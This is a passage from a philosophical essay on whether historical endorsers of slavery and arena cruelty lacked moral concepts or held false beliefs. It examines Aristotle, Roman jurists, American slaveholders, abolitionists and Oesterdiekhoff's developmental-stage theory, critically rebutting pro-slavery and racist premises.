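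Spierenburg thinks the change was mainly in whom people felt for and how much suffering they could bear to watch. His account fits restricted scope, or a failure of sympathy, better than a missing concept. Foucault's explanation implies even less about moral understanding, since officials could abandon public torture without deciding it was wrong. Hunt comes closest to describing a conceptual change, because she thinks people acquired a new understanding of the self and the body and a new idea of human rights. But a spectator could lack the concept of a human right and still know what cruelty was, as Montaigne did.

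Hunt also describes how Voltaire changed his mind. In 1762, the authorities in Toulouse broke Jean Calas, a Protestant merchant falsely convicted of murdering his son, on the wheel. Voltaire campaigned to clear Calas's name, but at first he objected mainly to the religious prejudice behind the conviction and said little against the method of execution. Within a few years, after reading Beccaria, he was attacking judicial torture itself and claiming that natural compassion makes everyone hate it. He had by then been writing about cruelty and injustice for decades, so it is hard to argue that Beccaria had to teach him either concept.

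## What defenders of slavery wrote

Unlike the crowds at the arena, slavery's defenders left treatises, sermons, speeches and court opinions, so we can check their premises. The oldest surviving systematic defence is Aristotle's, from the fourth century BC. He wrote it partly to answer people who already thought slavery was unjust.

### Aristotle's case for natural slavery

Aristotle, in *Politics*, reports that his opponents thought only law, not nature, made one person a slave and another free. They concluded that slavery was unjust. Many jurists, he adds, "detest the notion" that a man may own another merely because he is stronger. Aristotle replied that some people are slaves by nature and that it is good for them to have masters. His argument goes roughly like this:

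1. A slave is a living tool who belongs entirely to a master.
2. In anything made up of parts, one part rules and another obeys, as the soul rules the body and people rule tame animals. Both are better off when the better one rules.
3. Some people are as inferior to others as the body is to the soul. Their best work is physical, and they have enough reason to follow someone else's thinking but none of their own.
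4. These people are therefore better off with masters, and enslaving them is right.

To defend slavery as the Greeks practised it, he also needed to show that most actual slaves were people of this kind. He did not, and several of his admissions count against it. He wrote that nature means to give slaves strong bodies and free men upright ones but that "the opposite often happens", and that the beauty of a soul is invisible. He allowed that a war might be unjust, in which case the victors have no good claim to their captives. An essay in The Philosopher lists how ancient slaveholders acquired people, and none of the methods selected those who could not reason. Slaveholders raided for people, took prisoners in war, made agreements with the destitute and collected abandoned children.

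The claim that such people exist in any number is empirical and false. Aristotle knew of evidence against it. He remarks that rich masters leave their households to stewards to free their own time for philosophy or politics, and Greek stewards were often slaves. These stewards had to reason every day to buy food, keep accounts and manage other slaves.

Even if natural slaves had existed, Aristotle's conclusion would not follow. A person who needs guidance might be better off with a guardian, but a guardian does not own his ward or put him to work for his own profit. To justify ownership, Aristotle needed the moral premise that people with more reason may use people with less of it as tools. Later in *Politics* he acknowledges that a master rules mainly in his own interest, and he recommends promising slaves their freedom as a reward, which makes little sense if they are better off as slaves.

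Aristotle's mistakes look like false beliefs. He conceded that his opponents "have in a certain way right on their side", and he agreed with them that force alone cannot make slavery just. He thought that enslaving the wrong person did that person an injustice, so his concept of justice covered slaves. He was wrong about whether natural slaves exist and about what a superior may do to an inferior, and both errors were convenient for him because he owned slaves.

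### Slavery as a necessity

Bernard Williams argued in *Shame and Necessity* (1993) that Aristotle's defence was unusual, because most Greeks did not think slavery was just. In his view, they saw enslavement as a terrible misfortune that could happen to anyone whose city lost a war. But they could not imagine their way of life without slaves, so they seldom treated slavery as a question of justice.

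Aristotle gives some support to this reading. In explaining what kind of tool a slave is, he says that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre by themselves. He meant this as a fantasy, like the self-moving tripods that the god Hephaestus makes in Homer, but it suggests that he, too, thought people kept slaves because somebody had to do the work.

Roman lawyers did not rely on the idea that some people are slaves by nature. In the sixth century, the emperor Justinian's officials compiled the Digest, a collection of earlier jurists' opinions. One passage, which Macmillan's *Slavery in Justinian's Law Code* reprints, defines slavery as an institution by which one person subjects another to his control, "contrary to nature". Other passages, in *Due Process, Equality, and Slavery in Later Roman Law*, state that under natural law everyone was born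 free and all men are equal. The Digest also allowed courts to torture slaves and told judges not to believe a gladiator's testimony unless he had been tortured first.

The jurists who called slavery "contrary to nature" may have meant only that it was a human invention, not that it was wrong. The phrase gave slaves no right to freedom. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Romans could accept slavery only because they thought slaves were a lower kind of being. Augustine similarly wrote in *The City of God* that by nature nobody is the slave of another person, that slavery is a punishment for sin, and that slaves should serve their masters willingly until God puts an end to human power.

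Many people in early modern Britain seem to have held a similar view. A visitor to Britain around 1700 would have heard slavery described as a moral evil, but hardly anyone would have said that it could end, according to the introduction to *Abolitionist Ideas*, an interview with the historian John Coffey. In *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, Ryrie (2015) describes the old consensus as the view that slavery was "a tolerable evil".

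Someone who thinks slavery is evil but unavoidable does not reject any moral fixed point. He can agree that treating people as property is pro tanto wrong and still think that a city cannot be fed without it. His main mistake is about what a society needs. But calling slavery necessary can also involve a moral mistake. Greek citizens needed slaves partly to have time for politics, and anyone who considers that a necessity has already decided that the citizens' leisure matters more than the slaves' freedom. Williams's claim also depends on texts by free men, most of them well off, who could easily regard slavery as simply bad luck.

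### Lawmakers and owners who conceded the wrong

South Carolina's legislators passed a new slave law in 1740, the year after about 20 white people and at least 100 slaves died in the Stono Rebellion. *The South Carolina Slave Code, 1740* declared slaves to be personal property, like livestock, and allowed any white person to kill a slave who struck him while resisting questioning. It also called cruelty "odious" to everyone with "any sense of virtue or humanity", and fined owners who inflicted it. An owner who wilfully murdered a slave had to pay £700 and could never hold public office. The fine was £350 for killing a slave in sudden anger or by excessive punishment, and £100 for castrating a slave, putting out an eye or cutting out a tongue. Teaching a slave to write also carried a £100 fine.

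The clause on cruelty made an exception for whipping, beating with a stick, putting in irons and imprisonment. The legislators had a concept of cruelty and did not restrict it to white victims, but the punishments they allowed owners to inflict on slaves were appalling. Elsewhere in the code they made it an offence to work a slave more than 15 hours a day in summer. They also based a slave's right to a hearing on "natural justice", which they said forbids condemning a person "of what condition soever" without one.

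Their motives were mixed. They had just survived a rebellion and said openly that they wanted public order, and a brutal owner might provoke another revolt. Even if the noble preamble was for show, they expected their readers to agree that cruelty to a slave was wrong. Cambridge Papers' *The abolition of the slave trade* recounts that the evangelist George Whitefield similarly deplored the cruelty of American slave owners but never condemned slavery itself, and that he owned more than fifty slaves in Georgia.

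Patrick Henry, the Virginian politician, went further and conceded that slavery was wrong. In January 1773 he wrote to a Quaker that he owned slaves he had bought himself, because of "the general inconvenience of living here without them". He added, "I will not, I cannot justify it." Abolitionists reprinted the letter in 1853, in a version that appears in The Liberator Files' *Opinions of Constitutional Fathers*. Henry also wrote that every thinking, honest man rejected slavery in theory, though few did in practice. He was surely exaggerating, but the remark would have made no sense in a society that lacked the idea that slavery was wrong.

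Henry kept his slaves until he died, but he was not an endorser, since he disapproved of owning them. His letter is a reason not to infer people's moral beliefs from the fact that they owned slaves.

Thomas Ruffin, a judge on North Carolina's supreme court, is harder to classify. In 1829 John Mann shot at Lydia, an enslaved woman, as she ran from him. A jury convicted Mann of assault, but the supreme court reversed the conviction, as AAIHS's *State v. Mann* describes. Ruffin wrote that "the power of the master must be absolute" to make the slave's submission perfect. He confessed that he felt the harshness of this as deeply as anyone, and wrote that "as a principle of moral right, every person in his retirement must repudiate it". By "retirement" he meant private reflection. But he said that slavery could not exist without such power and that there was no remedy.

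Ruffin also rejected the idea that slaves worked for their own good, a premise that both Aristotle and many of Ruffin's fellow southerners relied on. Even the dullest slave, he wrote, must know that he does not labour out of natural duty or for his own happiness. Harriet Beecher Stowe, the antislavery novelist, respected his candour. Another commentator, quoted in NCpedia's *State v. John Mann*, remarked that Ruffin combined an admission that slavery was morally wrong with "the most resolute determination to support it".

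Ruffin endorsed the ruling, at least as a judge, but he plainly understood what was wrong with it. He may have falsely believed that a judge's duty to uphold the law outweighed the wrong to Lydia, or he may have known it did not and ruled for Mann anyway. Ten years later, in State v. Hoover, he ruled that masters must not kill their slaves. Kodama examines this change in a Japanese study of the two opinions. The later ruling suggests that the necessity he appealed to was less absolute than he claimed.

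### Slavery as a positive good

In the early 1830s, southern defenders of slavery stopped making excuses for it and began to praise it, according to EBSCO (2023). They were responding to abolitionists who denied that slavery was tolerable even for a time. Richard Fuller, a minister and slaveholder from South Carolina, wrote in an 1844 letter that abolitionists considered slavery always a sin and thought owners should abandon it at once, whatever the consequences. Roberts recounts in *Scripture in the Public Forum* that Fuller denied slavery was in itself a sin. Abolitionists would have recognised most of his summary of their position, so he evidently understood what he was rejecting.

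Four of the best-known defenders reasoned quite differently. Calhoun gave his "positive good" speech in 1837. James Henry Hammond, also a senator from South Carolina, told the Senate in 1858 that every society needs a class to do its drudgery. He compared this class to a mudsill, the lowest timber of a building. George Fitzhugh, a Virginian lawyer, attacked free labour in *Cannibals All!* (1857). The Presbyterian theologian James Henley Thornwell preached *The Rights and Duties of Masters* (1850) to dedicate a church for Black worshippers in Charleston.

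| Writer | Main factual claims | Main moral claim | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun | Every wealthy society has lived off the labour of some of its members. Slaves are better cared for than Europe's poor. | An arrangement that benefits both races and keeps the peace is good. | Races of supposedly unequal intellect living side by side |
| Hammond | Someone has to do the menial work. Black people are suited to it and content. | A society may force people into work that suits their abilities. | Black people only |
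| Fitzhugh | Free workers are worse off than slaves, because employers abandon them when they are old or ill. | The weak are entitled to a master's protection more than to liberty. | In principle, white workers too |
| Thornwell | The Bible regulates slavery and nowhere condemns it. | A master has a right to a slave's labour, though not to his person, and owes him duties in return. | Everyone, but according to their station |

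Hammond restricted the scope of his moral concepts most openly. He told northerners that their own hired labourers were slaves in all but name, and that this degraded them because they were white, "brothers of one blood" with their employers. He did not think the same treatment degraded Black people, but he also tried to justify the difference by claiming that Black people were less intelligent and did not mind. If his concept had just been the narrower "wrong to do to one of us", he would not have needed to make claims about their abilities or feelings.

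Fitzhugh and Thornwell do not fit this pattern. Fitzhugh thought Black people were like children and especially needed masters, but his argument applied to anyone who was poor and weak. Thornwell insisted that Black people had the same blood and sinful nature as white people and that Christ had died for them too. He said he was not ashamed to call a slave his brother. Psychologists have studied whether people must see their victims as less than human before they can approve of harming them. Thornwell, at least in his sermons, approved of slavery without seeing slaves as less than human.

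His treatment of the Golden Rule shows how someone could keep a moral principle and avoid its consequences. In 1767 a Virginia newspaper printed an address, now in Encyclopedia Virginia, that asked readers whether they would not abhor anyone who enslaved them and their descendants. Thornwell answered this kind of argument by saying that the rule only requires us to treat slaves as we could rightly expect to be treated if we were slaves. On his reading, a master who imagines himself as a slave may conclude that he should give his slaves enough food, but never that he should free them. This reading assumes that slavery is legitimate, which is what the Golden Rule was supposed to test.

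The factual claims were mostly false, and some were easy to check. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), the philosopher Anderson points out that slaves constantly escaped to the north, while no stream of free workers went south to ask for masters. Northern workers also told slavery's defenders that they preferred to keep their own wages. This evidence all but refutes Fitzhugh's comparison, because the people whose welfare he compared chose freedom over slavery whenever they could.

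Correcting the facts about diet and old age would not have been enough, however. Even if slaves in South Carolina really had eaten better than mill workers in Manchester, it would still have been wrong to sell their children. All four writers also held a false moral belief, that a slave's refusal does not count against an arrangement others consider good for him. They tended to apply this belief only where it suited them. Calhoun, for example, would not have accepted that someone could own him because it improved his diet.

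Some antislavery writers shared some of these premises. Many in the eighteenth century accepted that enslaved people seemed morally or intellectually inferior, but argued that slavery had caused this, according to *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments*. This answered the racist claim that they were inferior by nature, but some people used it to oppose immediate abolition. William Wilberforce led the campaign in Parliament against the British slave trade. In 1807, the year Britain abolished the trade, he wrote that slaves were "as yet incapable" of enjoying freedom, according to the Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters*. If sharing a premise with Hammond were a sign of conceptual incompetence, some leading abolitionists would show it too.

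### What owners knew

Enslaved people studied their owners closely, with good reason. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, told a white audience in *What to the Slave is the Fourth of July?* (1852) that he would not bother to prove that slaves were human. He argued that slaveholders had already conceded it by making laws for slaves that nobody makes for cattle. Virginia could execute a Black man for 72 crimes but a white man for only two, and Southern states punished people who taught slaves to read or write.

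South Carolina's code supports him. The legislators required slaves to carry a ticket when they left a plantation, banned them from keeping drums that could be used to signal one another, and imposed the death penalty for enticing a slave to run away. Lawmakers who believed that slaves were content, or that they could not reason, would have had little reason to pass these rules. Douglass had met the same attitude as a boy in Hugh Auld's house. When Auld found his wife teaching Douglass to read, he told her to stop because it would make the boy unfit to be a slave. Auld evidently thought that Douglass could learn and would not accept being a slave once he had.

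Douglass also said that every man on earth knows slavery is wrong *for him*. This is weaker evidence about what owners believed. Aristotle could have agreed that slavery would be wrong for Aristotle, since he thought he was free by nature. The remark shows that owners had the concept of a wrong they could suffer, but not whether they saw that slaves suffered the same wrong.

Harriet Jacobs wrote in *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861) that her first mistress taught her to read and to love her neighbour as herself, but bequeathed her to a five-year-old niece. "I suppose she did not recognize me as her neighbor," Jacobs wrote. The niece's father, whom Jacobs called Dr Flint, harassed her sexually for years. He told her that she was his property and had to obey him, but he kept up an appearance of decency in the town. He hid his behaviour because he knew that other people would disapprove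 of it. He probably also knew why they might think it wrong, though he may not have thought so himself.

Douglass and Jacobs wrote to win support for abolition, so they had a reason to portray owners as hypocrites rather than sincere believers. But some insiders gave similar testimony. In *The Barbarism of Slavery*, Charles Sumner, an antislavery senator, quoted a daughter of Judge Grimké of South Carolina. She said that only people who had belonged to a slaveholding community could have any idea of its "abominations", and compared it to a whitewashed tomb full of bones. The laws are better evidence than either kind of testimony, because slaveholders wrote them for their own use and had no reason to make themselves look dishonest.

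Historians have argued for decades about whether slaveholders felt guilty. Charles Sellers claimed in 1960 that white southerners were torn between slavery and their belief in liberty, and that their loud defence of slavery was a sign of guilt. James Oakes later found signs of guilt among evangelical slaveholders who feared for their souls. Eugene Genovese disagreed. In *The Mind of the Master Class* (2005), he and Elizabeth Fox-Genovese argued that most slaveholders sincerely believed that God approved of slavery. In their view, slaveholders felt guilty about how they treated their slaves, for example when they broke up marriages, but not about owning them. Gaines Foster reviewed the dispute in 1990 and doubted that guilt was widespread.

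People on both sides can explain the same evidence. A passionate defence of slavery may come from a guilty conscience or a clear one, and a diary that never mentions the subject may reflect repression or indifference. Sellers's argument is particularly vulnerable to this problem, because almost anything a slaveholder wrote could count as a sign of guilt. The direct confessions, such as Henry's, are convincing but few, and many come from the eighteenth century, before southerners began to call slavery good.

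Slaveholders could have had the concept of wrongness whichever side is right about their guilt over slavery. A slaveholder who felt guilty had the concept and knew that it applied to slavery. One who felt no guilt may have been incompetent with the concept, but he may just as well have held a false belief, like a doctor who prescribes a harmful treatment with a clear conscience. If Genovese and Fox-Genovese are right, slaveholders felt guilty about breaking up slaves' marriages, which they could not have felt unless they thought they could wrong a slave.

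### What changed people's minds

The minister William Henry Brisbane came to oppose slavery, apparently without having to be taught a new moral concept. If slavery's defenders had lacked such a concept, someone would have had to teach it to them before they could change their minds. Brisbane was born into a slaveholding family in South Carolina, and in 1835 he was attacking slavery's religious critics as a newspaper editor. He then tried to refute the antislavery arguments of Francis Wayland, a leading Baptist educator, and could not. He freed his slaves and fled to Cincinnati after two arrests and threats from a mob, according to Furman University's *Furman's Legacy of Slavery*. He spent much of his later life arguing from the Bible that slavery was wrong.

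If defenders of slavery held a false belief, we would expect cases like Brisbane's. He read an argument, tested it against a book he already trusted, and concluded that he had been wrong. But thousands of other southerners heard the same arguments and did not change their minds. In 1833 the American Anti-Slavery Society declared that it would rely on "the destruction of error by the potency of truth" (reprinted by Teaching American History). The historian Margaret Washington says in PBS's *Margaret Washington on moral suasion* that abolitionists who trusted in persuasion did not realise how deeply slavery was embedded in American society.

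Nigel Pleasants, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, doubts that failure to see that slavery was wrong was ever the main obstacle to ending it. *Would Aristotle Have Seen the Wrongness of Slavery* (Pleasants 2018) considers proposals to make people more moral by biomedical means, such as drugs. Pleasants thinks these proposals misunderstand how large moral changes happen, because people in the past had about the same moral capacities as people today. He cites the historian Thomas Haskell, who wrote that before the eighteenth century practically nobody, however compassionate, regarded slavery as "an intolerable evil". In earlier work, Pleasants had argued that people went along with slavery because they could not conceive of doing without it, which implies that a more compassionate Aristotle would have pitied his slaves but still kept them.

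The idea that people excused slavery as necessary fits Williams's Greeks and the Britons of 1700 well, and it explains why so many people could call slavery evil and do nothing about it. It fits the American South after 1830 less well. By then the northern states had ended slavery or were phasing it out, and Britain was about to free the slaves in most of its empire. Southerners could see that societies managed without slaves, and many of them now began to say that slavery was good, perhaps because the old excuse had become too weak. Some still claimed that their own society could not survive abolition, but Calhoun and Fitzhugh defended slavery as a good rather than a regrettable necessity.

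Anderson agrees with Pleasants that moral argument has limits, but she blames bias rather than a lack of alternatives. She thinks people with power tend to mistake their own interests for what is right. Abstract principles such as the Golden Rule did not settle the dispute over slavery, because each side could apply them differently. Her example of a biased opponent of slavery is the eighteenth-century philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who said women should have equal rights at once but most slaves should wait decades for their freedom. He acknowledged that slavery violated slaves' rights, so Anderson does not think he lacked the idea of a right. He applied it more urgently to white women than to Black slaves.

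She also thinks that people with power have to meet resistance they cannot ignore. Slaves ran away, broke tools and wrote about their lives, and abolitionists organised petitions and boycotted sugar. One of her lectures opens with John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace" and captained slave ships when he was already a devout Christian, apparently without scruples. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* explains that he came to look back on it with horror once the movement against the trade was under way. In 1788 Newton wrote that he would have left the trade sooner if he had thought it wrong, but that none of his friends had ever suggested it was. He blamed inattention and self-interest for people's failure to see the evil.

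Newton's explanation could be self-serving, since it is more comfortable to admit overlooking a wrong than ignoring one. But he describes nothing like learning a new concept. He was a preacher who had spent years examining his own sins, so he already knew what a sin was.

After emancipation, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States had to work out what free labour would mean, and many white abolitionists had fairly narrow ideas about it. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) argues that freed people contested the terms of their work and so won more freedom than those abolitionists would have given them. Their success also partly corrected racist beliefs about what Black people could do. This experience corrected the premise that Aristotle and Hammond needed, which armchair argument had not done.

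A critic in the online discussion *Moral bias and corrective practices* objects that Anderson draws a general law of moral progress from the history of one country. The criticism is partly fair, because abolition is a single, unusual episode, but Anderson does compare several countries. Christopher Brown, a historian of abolition, told 80,000 Hours that many civilisations had questioned slavery but that no lasting campaign against it arose until one began in eighteenth-century Britain. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he explains the timing largely by the American Revolution and its aftermath. If he is right, the moral ideas behind abolition were available long before anyone used them to organise a movement.

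Economic change probably helped, too. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) connects British abolitionism with the Industrial Revolution, which gave more influence to people who had little stake in slavery. Lost profitability alone does not explain why slavery ended. Slavery in the New World was very profitable, and the historian Seymour Drescher called Britain's abolition of its slave trade an act of "econocide", according to The New York Review of Books. An economic explanation can also account for who was free to notice that slavery was wrong without implying that they were the first to understand it.

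Abolition did produce some new ideas. American Protestants such as Wayland found no Bible verse that condemned slavery outright, so they argued that it had been acceptable in biblical times and had since become a sin. *The Problem of Moral Progress* calls this theory deeply unorthodox because it implied that God's moral demands unfold over time. Quobna Ottobah Cugoano, who was enslaved at 13 in what is now Ghana, drew on his own experience to explain what made colonial slavery unjust. *After Abolition* (Olsthoorn 2025) examines how he related colonial slavery to what he called lawful servitude.

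People used these new ideas about history, scripture and labour to apply older ideas of justice and cruelty more widely. The Virginian who appealed to the Golden Rule in 1767 used a principle that every Christian slaveholder knew. Wayland's theory comes closest to a new moral concept, but he already thought slavery was wrong and needed the theory to reconcile that view with the Bible. The strongest case for conceptual change concerns freedom. White abolitionists and freed people agreed that slavery should end, but they had to argue over whether a person with no land and no choice of employer was free.

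## Cross-cultural surveys and the claim of an earlier moral stage

Unlike slavery's defenders, most spectators at the Roman arena left no record of how they reasoned. In *The Arena Games in the Roman Empire*, the German sociologist Oesterdiekhoff (2009) argues that we can use modern psychology to learn how they thought. He claims that adults in premodern societies reasoned much as children do today, and that this explains why Romans enjoyed the games and accepted them as normal. If he is right, most Romans may have been incompetent with moral concepts, and the evidence for this would not depend on their approval of the games.

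### How psychologists score moral reasoning

Oesterdiekhoff starts from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children's thinking develops through four stages. Babies learn by sensing and moving. Young children can think about absent things but tend to concentrate on one feature at a time, so when someone pours water from a wide glass into a tall, narrow one, they say there is now more water. Older children get this right, but they reason best about things they can see. People begin to reason about hypotheses and abstractions only after the age of about ten, in the stage Piaget called formal operations.

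The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended this approach to morality. According to Crain's *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (1985), he went well beyond Piaget's first formulations. In his best-known interview, a woman is dying of cancer. A pharmacist who spent $200 developing a drug that could save her demands $2,000 for it. Her husband cannot pay, so he steals it. The interviewer asks whether the theft was justified and keeps asking why. Scorers then compare the person's reasons with examples in a manual. They focus much less on the verdict, because people at any stage can defend either one, as these invented answers illustrate.

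| Stage | What matters most | A reason to steal | A reason not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | People will blame him if she dies. | He will go to prison. |
| 2 | One's own interests | He needs her. | She isn't worth a prison sentence. |
| 3 | The approval of people close to you | A good husband would do it. | His family would be ashamed of a thief. |
| 4 | Law and social order | He took on a duty when he married. | Nobody is safe if people break laws when it suits them. |
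| 5 and 6 | Principles that can override the law | Her life matters more than property. | Other patients have an equal claim to the drug. |

Kohlberg called the first two stages preconventional, the middle two conventional and the last two postconventional. Oesterdiekhoff quotes a preconventional answer from Jimmy, a ten-year-old American. Jimmy thinks the husband should steal the drug if he loves his wife, but need not save her if he wants her to die. He says the pharmacist has a right to his price because of what he invested, and also that the judge should imprison the pharmacist for charging so much. Oesterdiekhoff claims that adults in premodern societies typically answer the same way.

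### From village interviews to ancient Rome

His argument has four steps:

1. In the twentieth century, researchers found that adults with little schooling in non-industrial societies rarely reached formal operations. These adults scored at Kohlberg's stages 1 to 3, and only leaders reached stage 3.
2. Modern schooling and culture take people further, so people who lived before them must have stopped at the same point. Oesterdiekhoff puts more than 90% of people in pre-industrial societies at stages 1 and 2.
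3. Someone who cannot consider the height and width of a glass together will also struggle to consider the victor's and the victim's points of view together.
4. Roman spectators therefore identified with the killer and lost sight of the victim. They were also worse than modern adults at controlling sadistic impulses.

The step from living villagers to ancient Romans is the hardest to defend. The psychologist Carolyn Pope Edwards, whom Oesterdiekhoff quotes in support, was describing "small scale societies such as isolated tribal communities". Rome was a huge city with law courts, written statutes and schools of rhetoric, and much of Cicero's *On Duties* is about which obligations take priority when they conflict. Oesterdiekhoff could reply that a few educated men had outgrown their society, and he accepts that Seneca and Tertullian condemned the cruelty of the games. But he also stresses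 that the state elite filled the front rows of the Colosseum and enjoyed the show as much as anyone, so the best education in Rome apparently did not have the effect his theory predicts.

He links the water test to cruelty by analogy, and cites no study showing that people who fail the test are more likely to enjoy or approve of cruelty. He also weakens his claim about the spectators. He first says they had no empathy at all for the victims, but later calls it "psychologically impossible" that they never felt any sympathy. His final position is that they could pity a particular gladiator they liked without concluding that nobody should suffer that fate. That sounds more like a concept they applied narrowly than one they lacked.

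Oesterdiekhoff also argues that fights between men in front of an audience, cruel public executions and violent animal shows existed in all premodern societies and in no modern one, though he does mention Spanish bullfighting. The !Kung San, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, are a clearer exception. *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) quotes an ethnographer who reported that the !Kung attach no value to fighting and have no duels, wrestling matches or games of strength. If some societies at the same supposed stage built arenas and others had no fighting contests, the stage doesn't explain the arenas.

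His figures for modern people cause a similar problem. Only about 20% of adults in industrial societies reach stage 5, the first postconventional stage. He also cites a finding from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments that 75% of postconventional people refused to give electric shocks, compared with 13% of everyone else. On these figures, most modern adults belong to the group that usually obeyed, so their stage of reasoning cannot be what makes a modern arena, in his words, "absolutely unthinkable".

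### The intelligence scores

Oesterdiekhoff supports his account by claiming that premodern populations have IQ scores between 50 and 75, compared with 100 in Britain today. No Romans took intelligence tests, so the scores come from people tested in the past century or so, many of whom had little schooling and no experience of such tests. *What is cultural about crosscultural* (1979), by the Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition, discusses how hard such results are to interpret. It quotes a warning that group tests reveal the products of thinking but not the processes behind them, and an anthropologist's complaint that the measures may be full of the researchers' own cultural biases.

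Average IQ scores have also risen steeply in industrial countries within a few generations. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it. Oesterdiekhoff treats the rise as evidence that people have become more intelligent. In the 1987 article that Oesterdiekhoff cites, Flynn instead argued that the tests measure something only weakly related to intelligence. In any case, an adult's IQ compares him with other adults, so a low score does not mean that he thinks like a child.

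### What a low stage measures

Kohlberg's stages are better supported than these IQ estimates. John Snarey (1985), in *Cross-Cultural Universality of Social-Moral Development*, reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Considerations of Kohlberg’s Theory* summarises the cross-cultural research as showing that people go through the stages in the same order but at different rates. Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, concluded that the criteria for a strict stage model hold universally. So Kohlberg's scheme seems to measure something real about how moral reasoning develops.

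Snarey's review does not support Oesterdiekhoff's use of it, however. Snarey found conventional reasoning in almost every society where researchers had interviewed enough adults, which is hard to reconcile with a figure of over 90% at stages 1 and 2. He found no postconventional reasoning in traditional villages, but he suspected that the scoring favoured middle-class people in complex urban societies. Kohlberg had developed the scheme from interviews with white American boys, and its highest level assumes that individual principles should override tradition. Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin (2021), in *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, also consider that lower scores may reflect a different way of justifying judgements.

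In Tietjen and Walker's study of Papua New Guinea, which Oesterdiekhoff cites, village leaders blamed the whole community for the husband's theft because nobody had helped him when he asked. A scorer looking for a conflict between a right to life and a right to property may not know how to score this answer, but it is a serious moral thought, and arguably a better one than some of the answers in the manual.

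Schooling matters too, because pupils get years of practice at answering a stranger's questions about imaginary people without changing the story. A farmer who asks why the husband didn't borrow from his brothers may be reasoning sensibly about how people in his village raise money. Someone who settles disputes face to face has little occasion to talk about the needs of a legal system, the kind of talk that earns a stage 4 score.

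### Whether a low stage would show a missing concept

Even if most Romans reasoned at stage 2, they could still have had the concept of wrongness. Oesterdiekhoff reproduces Kohlberg's figures for industrial populations, in which 64% of people at stage 2 and 63% at stage 4 thought the theft was justified. They differed more about punishment. Only 12% at stage 2 thought the judge should spare the husband prison, compared with 46% at stage 3 and 42% at stage 4. People at different stages were evidently considering the same question and often gave the same answer for different reasons.

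Young children are also more competent than the comparison implies. *Preschoolers Focus on Others’ Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments* (2018) reports experiments in which children watched puppets whose intentions did not always match the results of their actions. When asked who was nicer or who should be punished, the children tended to go by intentions. Three- and four-year-olds did so less consistently when asked which puppet they liked. Apparently they could distinguish judging someone from liking them, which is an early part of having moral concepts.

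Jimmy's remark that a husband need not save a wife he wants to be rid of is the strongest evidence of incompetence with moral concepts. An adult who sincerely believed this and could not see why anyone would object might have a poor grasp of what "wrong" applies to. But he might instead hold the false moral belief that people owe help only to those they love. We could not tell which from his moral stage, so we would have to see how he responded to objections.

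Piaget thought that young children judge an act by the damage it does rather than the intention behind it, and Oesterdiekhoff compares this with ancient laws that punished people for accidents. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested how far adults in different societies take intentions into account. They told short stories to 322 people from eight small-scale societies, from Los Angeles and from a Ukrainian village. The stories were about hitting someone, poisoning a village well, stealing a bag and breaking a food taboo. In some versions the person acted deliberately or had a motive, and in others he acted by accident or had a reason not to do it.

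Overall, acting deliberately or with a motive multiplied the odds of a one-point harsher judgement by five. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village. It was not significant overall among the Himba, herders in Namibia, or in Yasawa, Fiji. But people in every society, including Yasawa, took someone's reasons into account in at least some cases. They largely excused a man who hit someone in self-defence or to reach a bucket and put out a fire.

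The anthropologist Dan Sperber criticised the study in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* (Cognition and Culture). He doubted that words such as "bad" and "on purpose" meant the same in every language, and suggested that the Yasawans may have pointed to the middle of the scale because they thought that was the proper way to answer. Barrett replied that differences in interpretation might explain some or even all of the variation. That possibility is a good reason not to rank societies by their results, and it applies at least as much to Kohlberg's interviews.

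People can also set intentions aside while fully understanding them. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe how people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related. The same people understand the role of intention in other wrongs, and even in incest, so their view only superficially resembles Piaget's childish morality. They consider who is to blame separately from what would become of their society.

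In one of Barrett and colleagues' stories, a man hits a weak person because he believes that toughening people up is praiseworthy, though his community disagrees. None of the ten societies treated his belief as an excuse. This result bears directly on endorsers of cruelty, because it suggests that people in all ten societies thought someone can sincerely approve of a harmful act and still be wrong.

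### Which moral values most societies share

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's claim that the moral fixed points have near-universal endorsement needs a different kind of evidence, about what people judge right or wrong. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for such evidence in anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies. They tested the theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

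They read 3,460 paragraphs and found 962 judgements about these kinds of behaviour, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in the Pacific, where an ethnographer wrote that people admired open theft because it showed dominance. Respect for property appeared in 90% of the societies and helping relatives in 78%, but fairness in only 15%, partly because the coders defined it narrowly. A value's absence from the records doesn't show that a society lacked it, since ethnographers had written much more about some societies than others.

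This is strong evidence against the idea that whole societies lack moral concepts, but it has little bearing on the victims of the arena or slavery. The behaviors listed in the coding instructions included giving preferential treatment to one's own group, going to war to defend it, and not stealing "from your group at least". None of the seven values forbids killing an outsider. When the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that hitting someone is a basic moral violation everywhere, Curry and colleagues replied that harm is wrong only in some contexts. They predicted that people would regard some harm in conflicts between groups as morally neutral.

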